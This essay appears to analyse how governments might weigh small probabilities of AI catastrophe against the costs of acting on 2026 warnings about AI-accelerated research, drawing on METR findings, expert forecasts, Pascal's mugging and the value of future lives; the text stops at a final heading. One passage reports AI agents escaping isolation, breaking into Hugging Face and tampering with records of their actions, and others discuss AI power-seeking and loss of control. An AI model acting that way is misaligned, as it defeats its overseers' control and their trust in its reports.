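# Small Probabilities of Catastrophe in Government Decisions on AI Acceleration Warnings

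## What a warning about AI acceleration asks a government to decide

AI acceleration is a speed-up in AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research and development. The technical staff of an AI company write code, devise changes to how a model learns, test those changes on small models, and then train the next large one. When a model can take over part of this work, the same staff can produce more research, the next model arrives sooner, and that model can take over a larger part. Some people fear that this loop could run faster than anyone can check its results, and that humans could lose control of systems more capable than themselves. The worst outcome they describe is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

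Computer scientists have discussed this loop since the 1950s and 1960s, mostly as theory. In 2026 the warnings began to include measurements, many of them from inside the companies. Officials who receive such a warning have to decide whether to act and how hard, and nobody can tell them precisely how likely the disaster is. A simple argument for acting anyway is that a large enough loss, multiplied by even a tiny probability, still exceeds any ordinary loss.

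### The evidence behind the 2026 warnings

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the closest outside look at AI acceleration so far. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, did the work at the invitation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A team equal to two and a half full-time people studied the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team also saw measurements from several stages of training, benchmark scores of unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's summary, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating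 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.)

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks, those that a program or another model can grade, about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that progress on messier work may have sped up less. The main public measurement is a composite benchmark score, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and adds that METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80%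 of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence for that share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life" there.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR disclosed that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR's team had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's table, the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow the loop down. Unlike a newspaper reader, a government can compel disclosure. Mowshowitz, taking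 up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena the company.

Even people who accept the doubling disagree about what it means. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads it as the start of something much faster. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra argues that capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps two to three. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labor and experiments, which need scarce hardware. In a simple economic model where labor and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labor must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives a factor of four to nine. Cotra then raises the guess to about ten, because faster research uses up the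 easy discoveries sooner.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun that year. OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length, and coding agents were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic may have had the same one-off jump a year later. If so, the speed-up need not compound. METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, which is fairly consistent with this explanation. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders cannot determine whether the explanation is right.

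METR's concern is where AI acceleration leads; it did not find that existing models were about to cause a disaster. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

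The autumn's other main warning, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and senior figures at OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. The paper cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. It estimates that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

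Whether this produces an explosion depends largely on what economists call the returns to research effort, written *r*. Each advance adds to the automated workforce, but the next advance is harder to find. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the growth in the workforce outweighs the added difficulty, and fades if *r* is below 1. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings would take some 17 months, and by then a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes full automation and no shortage of computing power or data. The estimates of *r* are also uncertain, and for two of the three areas the 90% interval includes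 values below 1, at which there would be no explosion.

Some of the evidence that control could fail is less theoretical. In the summer of 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work on security tests in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, mentions tens of thousands of further incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic, most with no known harm. These incidents fall far short of human extinction. Chan and colleagues name extinction as the extreme case but give no probability for it or for an intelligence explosion. They argue instead from the size of the loss, writing that "the high stakes warrant serious further attention".

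### What a government could do, and what it would cost

A government has many options between ignoring such a warning and closing an AI company. Escalation is the move from one measure to a more intrusive one, and most of the steps appear in the paper by Chan and colleagues or in their shorter summary, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

The mildest measure is a duty to report. Companies would tell the government how much of their research AI performs, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending, and what has gone wrong. Reporting takes staff time and creates another place from which trade secrets can leak to rivals. The next step is to require audits. Auditors might evaluate a system before the company uses it internally, or work permanently inside the company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Audits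 delay each new system and require people who are hard to find; METR's team took eleven weeks to audit one company. A government could also require companies to run automated research on networks cut off from the internet, which would make the work slower and clumsier.

The harsher measures slow research itself. Officials could make further development conditional on safety requirements, or limit how much capabilities may grow in a given period. Either would delay the benefits along with the dangers, and if a new medicine arrives a year late, some of the people who needed it will have died. A training halt goes further. It would leave very expensive hardware idle and frighten investors, in an economy where AI capital spending may reach 2.5% of US GDP next year, according to a projection cited in Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* for the Council on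 Foreign Relations. AI stocks fell in September after the heads of the companies merely called for a slowdown. Shutting down a data center or a whole company would also cut off services that customers rely on, and would be harder to reverse than a halt with an end date.

Intervention also has a political downside, which grows with the power the government takes. Chan and colleagues point out that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research everywhere except at a favored company. They ask policymakers to weigh such abuse, and the harm from delayed progress, against the danger of doing nothing, but they quantify neither side. A government choosing between an audit and a halt needs a way to compare harm that is sure to occur with a disaster that will probably never happen.

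### Expected value and expected utility

The standard way to make that comparison is expected value, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a government can pay for only one of two programs. The first is a hospital program that will certainly save 100 lives, so its expected value is 100 lives. The second concerns an event that would kill all eight billion people on Earth, and lowers the probability of that event by one in a million. Its expected value is 8,000 lives, eighty times that of the hospital program, although it will almost certainly make no difference to anyone.

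The one in a million in this example is the risk reduction, the amount by which the measure lowers the probability of catastrophe. The baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe if the government takes no new measure, could be far higher. If the risk reduction were only one in a billion, the second program would save 8 lives in expectation, and the hospital would be the better choice. But extinction would also prevent the birth of every later generation. If those people count too, the second program is again the better choice, by a margin that grows with the number of future people assumed.

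Expected utility is the same sum taken over utilities instead of values. An outcome's utility measures how much it matters to the person choosing, and need not be proportional to its value. Most families would take a sure $1 million over a 50% chance of $2.5 million, although the gamble has the higher expected value, because the first million would change their lives more than an additional $1.5 million would. A utility scale that rises more slowly at higher values represents this caution.

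Caution can increase the weight of a remote catastrophe in a decision. Suppose utility is the square root of the number of people alive. The hospital program adds 100 people to eight billion, where extra people barely raise utility. The other program slightly reduces the chance that the number falls to zero, and utility drops steeply near zero. The second program therefore beats the first by about 160 to one, twice its earlier margin.

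### Pascal's wager, the mugging and fanaticism

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal made the most famous argument of this form. If people who doubt that God exists live as believers, they gain an eternity of happiness if God exists and give up some worldly pleasures if he does not. An infinite prize multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so Pascal told them to bet on God however strong their doubts. A reader can avoid this conclusion by refusing to assign infinite value to any outcome.

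*Pascal's Mugging*, a short 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, shows why that response doesn't avoid the problem. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon offers to return the next day with more money than Pascal's wallet holds if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal thinks this very unlikely, so the mugger asks how unlikely and raises the offer to match. When money is no longer enough to persuade him, the mugger claims magical powers and promises Pascal an enormous but finite number of extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is almost no chance that this is true, but he multiplies that chance by the size of the reward and gives up the wallet.

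Philosophers call it Pascal's mugging when someone extracts a concession by claiming stakes so large that even a negligible chance of the claim being true seems to justify it. A government could face this tactic from, for instance, a company that wants its competitors halted. The warnings of 2026 differ in one respect, because METR and the companies have taken measurements, which a mugger doesn't have. But they have measured the speed of research. The chance that faster research ends in extinction is still a matter of judgment, and that is the probability a government has to multiply by the stakes.

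Pascal's surrender is an instance of fanaticism, the thesis that an arbitrarily small probability of a sufficiently extreme outcome can outweigh any sure outcome, however good. Applied to losses, it means that one should accept any sure loss, however large, to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of something bad enough. Anyone who maximizes expected value and sets no limit on how good or bad outcomes can be must accept fanaticism. Most people find it very hard to believe, but philosophers have found it surprisingly difficult to reject without accepting other implausible conclusions.

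Fanaticism would make the decision almost automatic for officials who receive an AI warning. The same calculation that supports a reporting duty would also support an audit, then a training halt, then a shutdown, as long as each step reduced the risk slightly further. Better evidence that the danger was remote would make little difference, because a larger estimate of the loss could always offset it. Officials therefore have to decide whether a small probability of an existential loss should settle the matter in this way and, if not, what prevents it from doing so.

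## Which probability is small, and how far it can be trusted

An official responding to a warning needs three probabilities: the baseline risk of AI catastrophe, the probability that the warning is true, and the probability that the proposed measure would prevent a catastrophe, which is the risk reduction. People who argue about AI catastrophe often speak as though there were only one. To decide on a measure, a government has to multiply the stakes by the risk reduction, which can be tiny even when the baseline risk is high.

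### From a 5% risk to one in 100,000

A warning can be false even if a catastrophe happens. Suppose a company's engineers warn that humans will soon lose control of its automated research. They may be wrong, and a catastrophe may still come from a rival abroad or from terrorists who use AI to design a virus. They may also be right, and the company may shut the research down before anyone dies.

The warnings of 2026 combine a claim about speed with a claim about harm, and each has its own probability. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey about speed. The survey asked 8 experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. The claim about harm depends on a longer argument, which holds that AI systems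 with many different goals would all find power useful and so would take it from humans.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this doesn't follow. Money is useful for nearly everything, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. The argument has to show that AI systems would want power badly enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal reasoning nor the best-known mathematical theorem shows this. Some of Thorstad's own evidence is now dated. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether it would give everyone tumors in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right moral reasons. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 could presumably have explained why that was wrong, and they did it anyway.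 Still, breaking into a website is much less extreme than seeking power over humanity, and whether AI systems would accept that much harm to gain power remains open.

Suppose the baseline risk of catastrophe is 5% and a government is considering mandatory audits of the AI companies in its own country. If there is a one in five chance that a catastrophe would come from AI acceleration at one of those companies, the risk from that source is 1%. If there is a one in ten chance that auditors would have access to the right system when it mattered, that leaves 0.1%. If auditors with access would have a one in a hundred chance of spotting the danger and stopping a company that would otherwise have carried on, the audits lower the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 4.999%, a risk reduction of one in 100,000.

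These inputs are invented and rather pessimistic. With even odds at each of the three steps, the same audits would reduce the probability by about 0.6 percentage points, some 600 times as much. Even a reduction of one in 100,000 would save 8,000 lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill a tenth of the world's eight billion people. But multiplying the stakes by the full 5% would overstate that benefit 5,000-fold.

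### What experts and forecasters estimate

The 5% in this example is a real estimate from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and others whose predictions the Forecasting Research Institute tracks. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the risk of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the risk at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical work, those figures rise to 5% and 10%.

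The panel was comparing two whole worlds, and no single law moves a country from one to the other, so the gap between 1% and 5% should not be read as the value of slowing AI down. Some panelists also gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting. The median expert saw an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. Forecasts that include an expected government response are not quite baseline risks, because they understate the risk if governments do nothing.

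Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher figures over a much shorter period, partly because they asked about a much milder event. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, by spreading 100 points over five levels of harm for the years up to 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses (Hurricane Katrina cost more than that), or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy or privacy.

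Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. The figure for dangerous AI capabilities, a category that includes the ability to develop AI, was 21.5%. None of these percentages is an estimate of the chance of extinction. The experts were specialists in AI risk, many of them volunteers, and such people tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

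The study's second scenario offers something close to a risk reduction. If governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks, the estimated chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals people did not intend, falls by 8 percentage points to 9%. Eight points is 8,000 times the one in 100,000 in the audit example. But the scenario covers every sensible measure by everybody at once, and each expert could imagine a different package. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures work, so an official cannot tell from their results what effect an audit or a training halt would have.

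This disagreement also appears in older studies. The Forecasting Research Institute once brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%, and both estimates changed little after debate. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

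An official who asks chatbots instead will find a consensus that doesn't exist among people. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. About a fifth of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The models were probably repeating an average of what people have written, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the human estimates.

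### Lewis's one in a million

Comparisons with Pascal's mugging usually assume an extremely small probability, and 5% is not small. Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, makes this objection in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022). He uses "Pascalian" for odds so remote that acting on them feels like handing the mugger your wallet. Lewis suggests one in a million as a cautious boundary, because societies routinely guard against risks of that size as a matter of ordinary prudence. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airliners still have more than one engine, and pilots practice for engine failures in simulators. The chance that a planet-killing asteroid will strike in a given century is perhaps one in a million to one in ten million, and governments pay astronomers to look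 for one.

Critics can accept all this and reply that what looked Pascalian to them was the difference one measure or one person's career would make, not the baseline risk. Lewis offers a partial answer. A single pilot's briefing before takeoff lowers the chance of a crash by far less than one in a million, and one vote has a similarly small chance of deciding a large election, yet few people think conscientious pilots and voters are victims of Pascal's mugging.

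Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year. If each flight had a one-in-a-million chance of crashing, there would be dozens of crashes a year, so aviation precautions taken together almost certainly save lives. A government will face the arrival of very powerful AI only once, and a measure that lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000 will almost certainly make no difference to whether it happens. The search for dangerous asteroids is a better comparison, since there is only one Earth and the search will probably never find an asteroid that needs deflecting.

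The result also depends on how finely one divides the risk. Lewis estimates that crossing a road without looking adds a risk of injury of about 8 in a million each time, but the risk over a lifetime is thousands of times higher. Similarly, a government could split one AI law into a hundred clauses and judge each too trivial to consider. Lewis therefore amends the boundary to one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing the risk.

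The risk reduction from the audits in the example is ten times that boundary. If all three guesses about the audits are ten times too high, however, the reduction is one in 100 million, a hundredth of the boundary. Astronomers can work out the odds of an impact from long observation, but nobody has observed what auditors do during an intelligence explosion. One commenter on Lewis's post argues that the evidence behind a probability matters more than its size. On this view, it is fine to act on a one-in-a-trillion chance if solid evidence supports it, and a probability becomes Pascalian when someone has more or less made it up.

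### Whether such numbers can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think forecasts of extinction from AI are made up. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they consider how a forecaster might convince a skeptic. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event resembles a takeover by AI closely enough to count. Physicists can calculate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

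Past accuracy is not enough to decide which forecaster to believe about a small probability. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a rival who also knows them but never gives a figure below 1%. The rival overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But if the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, by less than a percentage point. With the most sensitive standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the perfect forecaster is better.

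The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the tournament's first 38 questions with known answers and found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. It also found that participants had underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. The expert panel also underestimated AI in late 2025, when its median member expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, as the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes. The panel's lower estimates, which assume that AI in 2030 is only an assistant, now look less relevant than the higher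 ones, although people who underestimate the speed of AI may still overestimate its dangers.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. They also object on political grounds, arguing that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that the median of a survey isn't such a reason. They want governments to refuse to restrict AI development and to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader's comment under the essay points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their belief that restrictions would increase it. Another reader doubts that a baseline exists for AI, because companies work on making their products controllable for commercial reasons, and no one can say how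 much of that work to leave out.

Even so, an official who refuses to name a probability still acts on one. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a proposal for how American agencies should assess extreme risks, takes this argument from the economist Milton Friedman. A commuter may insist that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but taking the subway only makes sense if the probability is negligible. Decision theorists add that people whose implied odds break the rules of probability can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A person can easily decline such bets, but a government that receives a warning cannot avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a choice.

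The implied number is often easy to calculate. Suppose a training halt would cause 10,000 deaths by delaying new medicines, and would halve the risk of extinction. A government that wants to save as many as possible of the eight billion people now alive, and counts only them, should reject the halt only if it believes the risk of extinction is below one in 400,000. This calculation doesn't establish the actual risk, and it would not satisfy a company whose business the government wants to interrupt, so the political objection stands. But the threshold is about 1,500 times lower than the median superforecaster's estimate in 2022, so whether the right figure is 0.38% or 3% hardly matters for this decision. The decision also depends heavily on whether the halt would halve the risk, which the surveys did not cover.

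### Shrinking a claim toward the prior

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a way to handle poorly supported estimates. It combines the estimate with a prior, which is what one would have believed before seeing the estimate. The noisier the estimate, the more weight the prior gets. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls surprising estimates toward the prior.

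Suppose an agency believes that new safety rules typically save about zero lives on balance, give or take 1,000. An analyst then estimates that a proposed rule would save *X* lives, give or take some error. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is *X* × 1,000² / (1,000² + error²). An estimate with a small error barely changes, but speculative estimates tend to have errors as large as the estimates themselves. If the error equals *X*, a claim of 1,000 lives shrinks to 500, but above 1,000, larger claims produce smaller combined estimates. A claim of 10,000 shrinks to 99, and a claim of one million shrinks to about 1.

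That solves the problem of Bostrom's mugger, whose promises keep growing while the evidence stays the same. Phillips-Robins applies the idea to regulation. An estimate that a policy would save ten lives may well be right, but an estimate in the billions is probably the result of a mistake in the analysis. Agencies should therefore be able to defend a policy with such a large estimated benefit in words as well as numbers.

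How reassuring this is depends on the prior. A bell curve nearly rules out enormous effects before anyone looks at the evidence. In wars and pandemics, a few extreme events account for most of the deaths, and a prior of that shape shrinks large claims much less. It is also unclear which past cases should supply the prior. AI acceleration looks far-fetched compared with ordinary safety rules, but less so compared with the invention of nuclear weapons. Lewis, replying to comments, is willing to cut estimates of AI risk by orders of magnitude if the idea seems outlandish, but thinks people should then take the reduced figure at face value. Cutting 5% a hundredfold leaves one in 2,000, which is still 500 times the one in a million that Lewis uses as a boundary.

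### When the safety argument is wrong

Doubt about an argument can also push a probability up. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the risk was almost zero. But the overall probability of disaster is the risk if the safety argument is sound plus the risk if it is flawed, each multiplied by the chance of that case. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious error. If the risk of disaster given such an error is 1%, the overall risk is about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the argument's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

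Experts do make such errors. In 1954, American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, but the force was 15 million tons. They had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

The safety arguments for automated AI research are much weaker than those for colliders. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on such research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because its sample was small and because of how its questions were framed. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating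 all of it. Much of the other evidence was not public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

A flawed safety argument limits how low a risk estimate anyone can defend. If an official thinks there is a one in ten chance that a company's argument is seriously wrong, and a one in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is, the official must put the overall risk at one in 1,000 or higher, even if the company's own estimate is one in a billion. The flaw doesn't prove that the models are dangerous, and METR later agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe.

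This lower limit applies to the baseline risk, not to the risk reduction. The case for a measure can also contain an unnoticed error, which could mean that the measure does harm. For example, a training halt might give the lead to a less careful developer in another country. Doubts about safety arguments can therefore make a catastrophe too likely to dismiss without making a given measure any more likely to help. To judge whether a measure would help, a government needs evidence about the measure itself, and there is far less of that than evidence about the speed of AI research.

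## How the size of the loss is counted

Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 8 lives in expectation if only people now alive count, but the figure could be in the millions if everyone who might ever live counts too. Better forecasts of AI would not settle which figure to use, because officials can agree on every probability and still disagree about whose lives to count.

### What people now alive would pay

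Regulators already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life.

Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on wage data and European agencies on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

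The figure of $10 million per life describes how people trade money against small risks, not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. A government that uses it spends roughly what its citizens would choose to spend on their own safety. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of the 330 million Americans, the audits that lowered its probability by one in 100,000 would save 330 lives in expectation, which is worth $3.3 billion. If they lowered the probability by only one in a billion, they would be worth $330,000, which is just enough to pay two auditors.

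### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies this method to extinction. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit the deaths. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and 4% may not have been the right amount. People also knew that staying at home would reduce infections, but nobody knows how much each dollar spent on AI safety would reduce the risk.

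The value of a statistical life gives a more direct estimate. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). But people would be protecting all their remaining years, perhaps forty or more, and could spread the payments. If the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years, people would pay at most roughly 5–10% of their income a year to remove the whole risk.

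Jones then builds a model to allow for spending that removes only part of it. A typical American divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or poses no further danger. Without any spending, the risk is 1%. Jones assumes that money can remove at most half of this risk, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If people spend a share *s* of GDP each year, the remaining risk is

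1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5¹⁰ˢ).

Each extra dollar spent on safety removes less risk than the one before and reduces people's well-being more, because they have less left to live on. The best level of spending is where one more dollar of safety is worth exactly what people give up for it.

In Jones's baseline case, that point comes at 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives results from 5.9%, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

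These percentages are inconsistent with the value of life used to calculate them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The mismatch seems to arise because Jones, in the March 2025 working paper, counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. If both calculations used ten years, the first dollar spent in the baseline case would buy about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be zero. Of the variations Jones tabulates, only the one with a future generation would still justify any spending, at about 5% of GDP.

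The willingness to pay $100,000 still holds after this correction and doesn't depend on concern for future people. But the right amount to spend depends mostly on how much risk the money removes, and Jones has no data on that, so he tries a wide range of values. He also takes AI development for granted and considers only how much to spend on making it safer, so a government cannot use his percentages to decide whether to halt training.

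### Bostrom's future lives

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined one war that kills 99% of the world's people and another that kills everyone. If only people already alive count, the second war is about 1% worse. Parfit thought it was many times worse, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing.

In 2013, Bostrom estimated how many people those generations could include. The Earth should remain habitable for about another billion years. If a billion people live on it at any one time, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out people who could settle space and minds that could run on computers. Including both raises the estimate to at least 10⁵² lives.

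On the lower estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves ten million lives in expectation. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $100 trillion, close to what the whole world produces in a year. On the higher estimate, the same reduction saves 10⁴³ lives. A reduction a billion billion times smaller would still save 10²⁵, so almost any reduction would justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive. No one could measure an effect that small, or even tell whether a given law would raise or lower the risk by that much.

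These totals count a happy life that never begins as a loss equal to the death of a living person, and many people disagree. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 survey in which only 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

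### Thorstad's formula

Even someone who gives future people full weight may doubt that there will be so many of them. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, assumes that every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in each century. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

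*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose a measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. It raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. If humanity survives, it gains the value of this century plus the expected value of all the later ones, which together come to *v*/*r*. The measure is therefore worth

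(*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*.

If every century carries the same risk, the value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future that survivors can expect, and these two effects cancel out. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it starts at 20% or 2%. Removing this century's risk completely is worth just one century, because the next century is as dangerous as before.

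If every century contains ten billion lives and carries a 20% risk of extinction, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a billion saves 50 lives in expectation. The same reduction saves ten million lives on Bostrom's lower estimate, and 8 if only people now alive count.

Thorstad also tries assumptions that favor larger stakes. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's 20% risk by 10% is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. If value stays constant but the risk is cut by 10% in every century, the cut is worth slightly more than half the value of the present century. The stakes stay modest in both cases because the risk remains high forever.

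### A small chance of a long, safe future

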